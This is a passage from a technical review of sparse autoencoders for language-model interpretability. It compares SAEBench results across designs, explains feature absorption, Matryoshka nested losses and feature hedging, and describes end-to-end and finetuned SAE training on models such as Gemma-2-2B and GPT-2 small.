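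The metrics measure different halves of the SAE. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that each latent was assigned another latent's direction. The probing score with five latents barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002 and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Probing and interpretability scores therefore don't measure the decoder directions that steering adds to the model.

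### Reconstruction rank and task rank

The table summarises the results for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, where the designs differed most. Where Matryoshka comes first, it does so mainly at L0 values between 40 and 200.

| Metric | Ranking of designs | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK first and ReLU last at low L0 | High |
| Automated interpretability | No winner reported | Low |
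| Sparse probing, k = 1 | Matryoshka best or near best; ReLU best above L0 = 200 | Moderate |
| Feature absorption | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst | High |
| SCR | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst | 20 to 200 |
| TPP | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst | Above 400 |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst | Above 400 |
| Unlearning | No winner reported; ReLU comparable to the rest | No pattern reported |

At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five were about equal, while p-annealing and ReLU were still worse.

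Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth for reconstruction but had the best scores on five of the eight metrics, probably because their nested groups keep general concepts from fragmenting into narrow latents. Karvonen and colleagues put the Matryoshka lead on SCR and absorption at 30–40%. Gated and p-annealing SAEs showed a smaller mismatch between reconstruction and task performance. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss, but p-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption, meaning that their latents less often missed cases of the concept they seemed to represent.

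The new activation rules of 2024 mattered less for task performance than for reconstruction. Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs all beat the ReLU SAE on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. But when Karvonen and colleagues compared these four and p-annealing with one another, they often had difficulty telling them apart.

*AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a rival design, reports scores for two of the seven, JumpReLU and TopK. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU scored 0.73 on sparse probing, 0.22 on SCR and 0.71 on RAVEL, while TopK scored 0.71, 0.20 and 0.70. At layer 14, TopK scored higher on RAVEL, 0.74 to 0.72. Chanin reran the metrics on one SAE with different random seeds and estimated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.031 for SCR with 10 latents. It was only 0.004 for RAVEL, so random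 seeds probably don't explain the reversal on that metric, and the better design may depend on the layer.

ReLU SAEs did worse on five of the eight metrics: the four above and loss recovered. However, those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the highest scores on probing with one latent. This may be because a probe learns its own threshold. If a latent fires strongly on French text and weakly on a lot of other text, the probe can ignore the weak activations, even though they would make the latent harder to interpret.

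All the designs had similar probing scores, and all beat the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues obtained by probing single entries of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. Single entries are a weak baseline, as they were in Gao and colleagues' test. A probe that the team trained on the whole residual stream of Pythia-1B was 94% accurate. In Chanin's runs on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE reached 72% with one latent and 85% with five.

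### The effect of L0

The best L0 depends on the metric. Descriptions of latents are most accurate at low L0, where each latent fires on less text. Reconstruction improves as L0 rises, and so do scores on absorption, TPP and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues had not expected TPP and RAVEL to keep improving beyond an L0 of 400, since most researchers use values between 20 and 200. They suggest that very sparse SAEs must represent several concepts with each active latent, which would make it harder to edit one concept alone.

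Like TPP, SCR zeroes a few latents and then measures the effect with a classifier, but its best scores came at L0 values between 20 and 200. The researchers had no explanation for this. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all the metrics.

Later papers support part of this pattern. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports strong interpretability at lower L0 on Qwen-2.5-3B, a model from another developer. For probing, the best L0 seems to depend on the datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests a new design at L0 values of 40, 80, 160 and 320. With 16,000 latents, an L0 of 320 was best in every setting on a probing suite that Chanin describes as having 113 datasets, but not always on SAEBench.

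RAVEL and TPP scores are highest at L0 values where Matryoshka SAEs often have no advantage. Matryoshka is the better choice on these metrics in the usual L0 range, but someone who only wants to edit attributes and doesn't need to interpret the latents might do as well with another design at a higher L0.

### Methods without an SAE

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that methods without an SAE beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. They kept those tasks because they aimed to compare SAEs with one another on a varied set of abilities. Their clearest comparison is on RAVEL, where they used labels to train a method that learns which directions in the activation to swap instead of choosing among an SAE's latents. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.706 for the larger Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's runs. The supervised method had more parameters to train and took 10 passes over the training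 data instead of 2.

The gap of 0.16 is much larger than the 0.01 difference between TopK and JumpReLU at the same layer. The SAE fixes the set of directions in advance, but the SAE edit also uses labels to train the mask that chooses among them, so the gap isn't strictly between supervised and unsupervised methods.

SCR's formula assigns a score of 1 to a supervised classifier trained on unbiased data, which serves as the ceiling. This classifier is not a fair baseline, because the task assumes that the experimenter has only biased data. But the SAE edit uses gender labels to find latents, so a natural baseline would use the same labels to remove a gender direction directly from the activation.

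The unlearning method comes from Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), who compared it with RMU, a method that finetunes the model. Suppressing a few biology latents removed some of the hazardous knowledge with little other damage. When they suppressed many latents to remove several topics, the side effects were similar to RMU's or worse. They concluded that SAEs or the intervention methods would have to improve before this approach could match finetuning.

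### How stable the rankings are

One SAEBench result reversed before the paper came out. In a trial version from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After the team adopted a better training recipe for ReLU SAEs, they had the most absorption of all the designs. Karvonen and colleagues think the earlier result was due to many dead latents. A comparison of designs can therefore depend on how well the researchers trained each one.

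The rankings also depend on the model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B. Their explanation is plausible, but the main ranking is then based on only one layer of one model. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. When the team ran the unlearning test on Gemma Scope SAEs, those from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B scored close to zero at every width.

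There are also few labelled concepts, such as professions, product categories, languages and first letters, and they involve only a small fraction of each SAE's latents. The unlearning test could use only one of the existing question sets because Gemma-2-2B lacked the knowledge needed for the others.

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its metrics in May 2026 and advised researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. TPP is very noisy when few latents are zeroed. With 20 latents zeroed, scores averaged 0.045, with a standard deviation of 0.016 across seeds. By Chanin's formula, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.06 to be reliably told apart, which is more than the average score.

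He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions, to check the metrics against how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. With 10 latents, TPP was almost uncorrelated with this match (−0.03). SCR's correlation was +0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 latents, an ideal SAE built from the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

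Oddly, the SCR scores of two BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B also fell during training. With 20 latents, they dropped by about 0.07 per billion tokens, while the score of a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50 rose slightly. Part of Matryoshka's lead on SCR may therefore come from BatchTopK SAEs scoring worse the longer they train. SAEBench trained its SAEs on only half a billion tokens, so the decline would account for a difference of roughly 0.03.

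The audit leaves part of the ranking intact. Matryoshka leads on RAVEL's disentanglement score, which was stable across seeds and improved during training. Probing scores tracked the true directions fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs at least partly covered. But SAEBench's version of probing uses only five datasets, and its noise threshold is 0.035, compared with 0.004 for the 113-dataset version. That is large when the designs' scores are so close. Chanin did not audit absorption or unlearning.

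Tests with known features have given conflicting results for Matryoshka SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, introduced the artificial activations that Chanin later used for the audit. On these activations, Matryoshka SAEs had the best probing scores and matched the true directions best, despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were about equal. These results agree with those on Gemma-2-2B. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, tested four designs on the same benchmark and found that Matryoshka recovered the true directions worst. At an L0 of 100, its average similarity to them was 0.375, compared with 0.489 for BatchTopK, 0.499 for JumpReLU and 0.825 for TopK.

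*SynthSAEBench* measures recovery by pairing each true direction with its own latent, while *Sanity Checks* uses the closest latent to each direction, even if another direction shares it. The two papers may also have trained their SAEs differently. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), experiments on board-game models with known features found no difference between Matryoshka SAEs and other designs.

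Scores also vary with the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations from three models. In the two setups they examined most closely (a BatchTopK SAE and a ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B), training on 5 million activations brought loss recovered, probing and TPP close to their values at 500 million. SCR, RAVEL and unlearning scores fluctuated without a consistent trend, unlearning most of all.

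SAEs with similar scores could still have mostly different latents. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents after 5 million training activations had a close match in the SAE trained on 500 million. After 50 million, 29% did. Someone who wants to steer with a particular latent can therefore find mostly different directions in two SAEs that perform similarly on a benchmark.

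## Matryoshka dictionaries and the problem of absorbed features

Matryoshka SAEs did best on most SAEBench metrics despite their mediocre reconstruction. They were designed to prevent feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples because a more specific latent already supplies the general concept's direction. Absorption makes an SAE sparser without making its reconstructions worse, so it improves scores on the usual proxy, the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

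### Why sparsity leads to absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues explained in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that the problem arises when one concept always comes with another. Whenever a word is "short", for example, it also starts with S. Suppose the model represents the initial S with a unit vector $\mathbf{s}$ and the word "short" with a unit vector $\mathbf{h}$ at right angles to it. The activation on "short" is then $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{h}$. On other words that start with S, it is $\mathbf{s}$ if we ignore everything except the first letter.

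In an SAE that is easy to interpret, one latent writes $\mathbf{s}$ and fires on every S-word, while another writes $\mathbf{h}$ and fires only on "short", so the L0 on "short" is 2. But the "short" latent could instead write $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{h}$, and the S latent could stay off on "short". The reconstruction would still be perfect, and the L0 would fall to 1.

All the main ways of training for sparsity favour the second solution. On this token, the L0 penalty of a JumpReLU SAE falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. An L1 penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, because a latent whose direction has length one needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ to reconstruct $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{h}$. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it can use the freed place for a latent that reconstructs something else.

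Chanin and colleagues checked this on artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then changed one feature so that it occurred only together with another, more common one. The SAE's latent for the rarer feature now added both features' directions to the reconstruction, and the latent for the common feature no longer fired when the rarer feature was present. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

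### A latent that misses "short"

To look for absorption in a language model, the team gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a dense linear probe on the activations and looked for the matching latent in the Gemma Scope SAEs. In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it activates on with the share of its activations that fall on S-words, was 0.81.

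Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although the dense probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model still favoured S over other letters. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that seems to represent only a word, judging by the text that activates it.

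Absorption harms probing and interventions in different ways. If other latents have absorbed 10% of the words that start with S, a probe that uses only the S latent cannot separate those words from words that start with other letters, because the latent is zero on both, and more labelled examples do not help. A dense probe can still separate them because the activation still contains the S direction.

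Zeroing the S latent to remove the letter has no effect on "short", because the latent is already off there. Zeroing the "short" latent does remove the letter, but it removes the word too. Steering with the "short" latent also pushes the model towards S.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues collected words that the dense probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than the rest and pointed partly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the dense probe classified correctly. This rate understates absorption because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent fires only weakly.

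Every SAE tested had some absorption, including ReLU and TopK SAEs trained on other models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The letter latents missed many words at low L0 and fired on many wrong ones at high L0, so raising L0 did not solve the detection problem. None of the Gemma Scope latents matched the dense probe.

Feature splitting is less harmful than absorption. One SAE split the concept "starts with L" between a latent for capital L and one for lowercase l, and a probe with k = 2 can use both. An absorbed concept may be scattered among many latents for individual words, too many for a probe with a small k to include.

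### The nested loss

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, left the encoder and decoder as they were and changed the loss. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes. For each size $m$, the first $m$ latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

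The last term is the extra loss from TopK training that prevents dead latents. For an SAE with 65,536 latents, the team used nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so training favours general concepts that help on many tokens. The last 34,816 contribute only to the reconstruction from the full dictionary and can be more specific. After training, people can use the full dictionary like that of any other SAE.

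In the "short" example, suppose the S latent comes first and the "short" latent second, with nested dictionaries of sizes 1 and 2. The table compares the two solutions on the token "short".

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire | S and "short" | "short" |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error with both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error with the S latent alone | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of errors in the nested loss | 1 | 2 |

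An ordinary SAE measures reconstruction error only with both latents, and absorption does not increase that error. The nested loss also includes the error with the S latent alone. That reconstruction misses only $\mathbf{h}$ when the latents are separate, but it misses both $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ under absorption because the S latent is off. Absorption therefore lowers the nested loss only if it reduces the sparsity penalty by more than the extra error of 1.

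This protection works only if the general latent is in a smaller group than the specific one. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction includes both, and absorption again carries no penalty. Using more groups should therefore reduce absorption further. Bussmann and colleagues found that ten groups had slightly less absorption than five, but recovered much less of the loss and had less interpretable latents. Three groups recovered more of the loss than five but did worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal (SCR). They chose five, which made training take about 50% longer.

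The team also looked at a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and still had one for female words in general.

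### Larger gains in separation than in probing accuracy

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. Its reconstructions explained 70% of the variance in the activations, versus 72% for BatchTopK. At higher L0 values, both SAEs did little harm to the model's predictions, and about the same amount.

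Sparsity can also lead an SAE to merge unrelated concepts, such as a colour and a shape, into a single latent for "red triangle". To test for this, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on each SAE's decoder directions. The smaller SAE explained 55% of the variance for their largest BatchTopK SAE but only 42% for the Matryoshka SAE, so the Matryoshka latents shared less content.

Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs ahead on five SAEBench metrics. Four of these concern how well the latents separate concepts: absorption, SCR, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and RAVEL.

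The fifth metric, the accuracy of a probe with one latent, differs little between the designs, although Matryoshka SAEs consistently beat BatchTopK. A tenfold reduction in absorption has little effect on probing, likely in part because these probing tasks average each latent over all the tokens in a text. If a latent misses a few words, its average over a paragraph barely changes, whereas the absorption test examines words one at a time. Less absorption may therefore matter more for detecting a concept on individual tokens than for classifying whole texts.

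The absorption figures also come only from tests of features for a word's first letter. Thousands of specific words could absorb each letter's feature, which is not true of most concepts, so Matryoshka SAEs may reduce absorption less elsewhere. Bussmann and colleagues found that, on a model trained on chess games, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. They suggested that an L0 of 150 or more is too high for this model because its activations have only 512 entries.

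### Feature hedging

Nesting may replace absorption with another distortion. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, point out that the first group in a Matryoshka SAE is trained much like a narrow SAE, and that narrow SAEs mix related concepts. An SAE with too few latents to give each concept its own can lower its error by adding a little of a missing concept to a latent for a related one.

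The "short" example shows why. Suppose that the S latent is the only latent and that one S-word in five is "short". If the latent reads and writes exactly $\mathbf{s}$, its error is 0 on the other S-words and 1 on "short", for an average of 0.2. Now tilt it towards $\mathbf{h}$ by an angle $\theta$, so that it reads and writes $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{s} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{h}$. The average error becomes

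$$0.8 \sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The error is smallest, at 0.153, when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, or at about 13 degrees. The latent then contains nearly a quarter as much of $\mathbf{h}$ as of $\mathbf{s}$. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial activations with the same proportions and found a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not help here because "short" never occurs without an initial S, so adding some of $\mathbf{h}$ does not make the latent fire more often. Hedging can also occur without a strict hierarchy. A narrow SAE can mix two features that merely tend to occur together, and if they tend to occur apart, it subtracts some of one from the other. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both correlated features correctly.

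A tilted S latent fires more strongly on "short" than on other S-words, which adds noise to a probe. Steering with it adds some of the meaning of "short" along with the letter. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging and absorption are among the main reasons SAEs do worse than supervised baselines, but they did not test how much of the gap either explains.

They did find signs of hedging in SAEs trained on language models. If a latent contains part of a missing concept, adding a latent for that concept should cause the old latent to lose that part. They added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. In one SAE, they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired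 on "rel", an HTML attribute common in such links.

On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and still above zero at 65,536. The first group in Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs has 2,048 latents, which is in the range where hedging is severe. Hedging might also help explain why Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs poorly matched the true directions in artificial activations, though the *SynthSAEBench* results conflict with theirs.

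### Balancing hedging against absorption

Absorption subtracts $\mathbf{h}$ from the direction that the general latent reads, which turns the S latent off on "short", while hedging adds $\mathbf{h}$. To balance these opposite effects, Chanin and colleagues proposed a balance Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies the loss for each group size by a weight $\beta_m$. It is a standard Matryoshka SAE when all the weights are 1, and an ordinary SAE when only the full dictionary has a nonzero weight.

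The first test of this used artificial activations with one general feature and three equally common specific features. Giving the inner group a weight of 0.25 made hedging and absorption roughly cancel, and the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly. When the three specific features had different frequencies, no single weight suited all of them. Even the best weight left slight hedging for the most common one and slight absorption for the rarest.

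The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five group sizes from 128 to 32,768, using ten random seeds for each setting. They gave the full dictionary a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant for each successively smaller group. With a constant of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, the SAEs did better than both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, and absorption remained low.

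However, SCR improved with higher constants. SCR and TPP should measure much the same thing, and the team could not fully explain the difference. Chanin's later audit advised against using either metric, so the probing result is better evidence for the correction than the TPP result is.

Two experiments by Bussmann and colleagues fit this account. In one, they weighted each group size by the number of latents it added, which in their five-group design roughly halves the weight from each group to the next smaller one. This reduced the damage to the model's predictions but made absorption and SCR worse, as expected if the smaller groups' weights were too low. In the other, they stopped the larger reconstructions from influencing the latents in smaller groups. Absorption fell at low L0, but probing and SCR got worse. Chanin and colleagues found that a similar change on artificial activations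 produced the most hedging.

Balancing the weights addresses only part of the problem, and Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate balance for each latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the nested design but tries instead to reduce redundancy among the latents and make their meanings more stable.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind (2025) used Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs and related networks that it announced in December. The collection covers every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. On its *Gemma Scope* page, Google DeepMind claims that this training helps the SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws".

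The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), does not test this claim. It evaluates reconstruction, how often latents fire, automated interpretability and the size of the graphs that trace how latents contribute to a prediction. The paper has no probing or steering tests and no comparison with SAEs trained without nesting. It lists as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting.

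These SAEs also penalize latents that fire often, which may work against the nesting. Bussmann and colleagues found that latents in the smallest group fired most often, as expected for general concepts. McDougall and colleagues report that their penalty can eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. An SAE without such latents cannot represent a concept as common as "noun" with a single latent, so it must leave the concept out or split it among several.

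## Training the dictionary on the model's later computation

Matryoshka training changes which groups of latents must reconstruct an activation, but the target is still the activation at one layer. End-to-end SAEs instead learn to preserve what the model later computes from that activation, especially its output. This reliably improves the model's predictions when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations, but gains in probing and targeted interventions have been small or mixed. The largest steering gains come from a single 2026 paper that did not compare its method with methods that don't use a dictionary.

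### Squared error and the effect on the output

Squared error weights each direction according to how much activations vary along it, but the model's later layers may depend much more on a direction with little variation.

Suppose an activation has two independent parts. One has a variance of 100 but no effect on the next token. The other is +1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one, equally often, so its variance is 1. The next token is "is" or "are", and the log-odds of "is" are four times the second part, so the model gives the right verb a probability of 98%. The table shows what happens if an SAE can keep only one part and replaces the other with its average.

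| Direction kept | Mean squared error | Variance explained | Probability of the right verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large variance | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| Small variance | 100 | 1% | 98% |

Ordinary training keeps the large direction, which leaves the model guessing between the two verbs.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe a similar mismatch in GPT-2 small. Before layer 10, activations vary most along a direction that almost exactly matches that of the very large activations on the first token of each text. Replacing the values along this direction on all later tokens with values from other texts barely changed the model's output. An ordinary SAE still reconstructed the direction accurately and had 593 latents in a cluster pointing partly away from that direction, while an end-to-end SAE had only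 two latents in the cluster.

### End-to-end losses

To train an end-to-end SAE, Braun and colleagues freeze the language model, replace the activation at layer $l$ with the SAE's output, and run the remaining layers. They then compare the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ with the original ones $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \phi \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

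The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. This loss never compares the activation with its reconstruction. The SAE could therefore produce the right output through computations in the later layers that the model does not normally use on that text. To discourage this, the team also tried a loss that matches the activations at the later layers:

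$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)} - \mathbf{a}^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\mathbf{a}^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$, and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(k)}$ is the activation at the same layer with the SAE in place.

The researchers trained SAEs with 46,080 latents at three layers of GPT-2 small. The table compares SAEs that raised the model's cross-entropy by similar amounts.

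| Layer | Increase in cross-entropy | L0, ordinary | L0, end-to-end | L0, end-to-end with later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015–0.020 | 73.5 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
| 6 | 0.124–0.145 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 0.122–0.144 | 162.7 | 62.3 | 70.2 |

Both kinds of end-to-end SAE needed at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE. At the same L0, they raised cross-entropy less than 45% as much. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. The ordinary SAEs had the original ReLU design with an L1 penalty, so these figures do not measure how much end-to-end training adds to a newer design such as TopK.

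Matching the later layers made the latents more reproducible. Two SAEs trained only on the output, with different random seeds, learned quite different latents, while two that were also trained to match the later layers learned similar ones. SAEs trained to match the later layers also seemed to split concepts less than ordinary SAEs. In one group of latents, the ordinary SAE had separate ones for "led by", "Posted by" and "killed by", while the end-to-end SAE's latents fired on "by" or "from" in many different contexts.

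The preprint by Braun and colleagues has no probing or steering test. In automated interpretability tests, SAEs also trained to match later-layer activations scored about the same as ordinary SAEs with a similar L0.

Training an SAE on the model's output probably affects probing and steering differently. The SAE can ignore information that the model does not use, even if a probe could detect it. Steering might benefit if the latents point in directions that affect the output more. But the usual steering method adds the reconstruction error back, so a lower output loss does not by itself improve the edit.

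### A short finetune at the end of training

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way to get most of the improvement in predictions. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and used the model's output only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. The finetuning loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\right)$$

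He recalculates $\alpha$ for each batch as the squared error divided by the KL divergence, so that the two terms have the same size. This keeps the total on the scale of the original loss, so a ReLU SAE can keep roughly the same sparsity penalty.

The finetune removed 20–50% of the increase in cross-entropy. On TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat end-to-end training from the start at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, and took about half the time. It did worse at an L0 of 20.

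Much of the error seems to have a simple cause. Training a rank-2 LoRA adapter, which can change the SAE's weights only along a very small set of directions, gave more than half the benefit of finetuning all the weights. Adding a small correction after the SAE's output gave about 60% of the benefit, but almost no further benefit if the SAE had already been finetuned. A correction this simple could improve the model's predictions without separating concepts any better.

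The benchmark results are consistent with that. Karvonen finetuned SAEs from the SAEBench suite for 15 million tokens each and ran the tests again:

| Design | Higher after finetuning | Lower after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
| TopK | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |

The changes were substantial for ReLU SAEs but smaller and less consistent for TopK. Since Chanin's later audit advised against using SCR and TPP, the most useful results are ReLU's gains on probing and RAVEL and TopK's loss on RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they reconstruct activations less accurately and suffer from shrinkage. If so, finetuning may partly repair a weakness that newer designs had already fixed.

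SAEs that used both loss terms throughout training did worse than ordinary ones on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP, although they harmed the model's predictions about as little as the finetuned SAEs did. Karvonen suspects the order of the training data is the cause. End-to-end training needs whole passages, so it cannot shuffle activations from different texts, and neighbouring tokens are correlated. But the ordinary SAEs in this comparison were trained on the same unshuffled text, so his explanation holds only if correlated tokens harm end-to-end training more than ordinary training. Increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 during finetuning made no significant difference to the scores.

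He also suggests that end-to-end SAEs may represent the model's computation more faithfully, but that this computation may be more entangled than the representations that score well on the benchmark. Even if so, a more entangled dictionary would make it harder to edit one concept alone.

### Adapting the language model to its SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) adapt the language model to a frozen SAE. They insert the SAE at one layer and add LoRA adapters to the attention and MLP parts of the model's layers. They train only the adapters to minimize the KL divergence between the original model's output and the adapted model's output with the SAE inserted.

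With 15 million training tokens, this removed 30–55% of the increase in cross-entropy for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adapting only the layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction from adapting all the later layers, which again suggests a simple error. On Gemma-2-2B, the method took 12 hours to reach a cross-entropy of 2.57, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. In Karvonen's comparison on the same model, finetuning the SAE worked slightly better than adapting every layer of the model.

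The researchers ran five SAEBench metrics on a TopK SAE with 18,432 latents and an L0 of 64, before and after adapting all the layers of Gemma-2-2B.

| Metric | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| SCR, average | 0.289 | 0.314 |
| TPP, average | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

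The probing gain of 0.028 is below Chanin's noise threshold of 0.035. The adapters can improve probing only because they also change the layers before the SAE, which changes its input activations. If they changed only later layers, every latent and therefore the probe's results would stay the same.

Chen and colleagues also tested steering with four latents, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. They changed the activation's component along the latent's direction:

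$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

They then measured how much steering raised the likelihood the model assigned to texts on the topic, on a scale where the original likelihoods ran from 0 to 100. The increase was larger in the adapted model than in the original, by 0.44 for Covid-19, 0.86 for machine learning, 0.97 for San Francisco and 2.50 for Donald Trump. All four 90% confidence intervals exclude zero, and unrelated texts did not become significantly more likely.

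These gains are small, and the test scored existing texts instead of generating new ones. It did not compare the method with prompting or with a steering direction from outside the SAE. The method also modifies the model, so a latent's effects may differ from its effects in the original.

Adaptation may be more useful for tracing computations through several SAEs at once, where reconstruction errors accumulate. With seven SAEs inserted in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78.

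### Predicting the next layer's latents

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train a sparse network at every layer so that its latents predict those of the next layer. Each network reads the activation $\mathbf{x}_t$ entering layer $t$, keeps its largest latents and predicts the next activation, which makes it a kind of transcoder:

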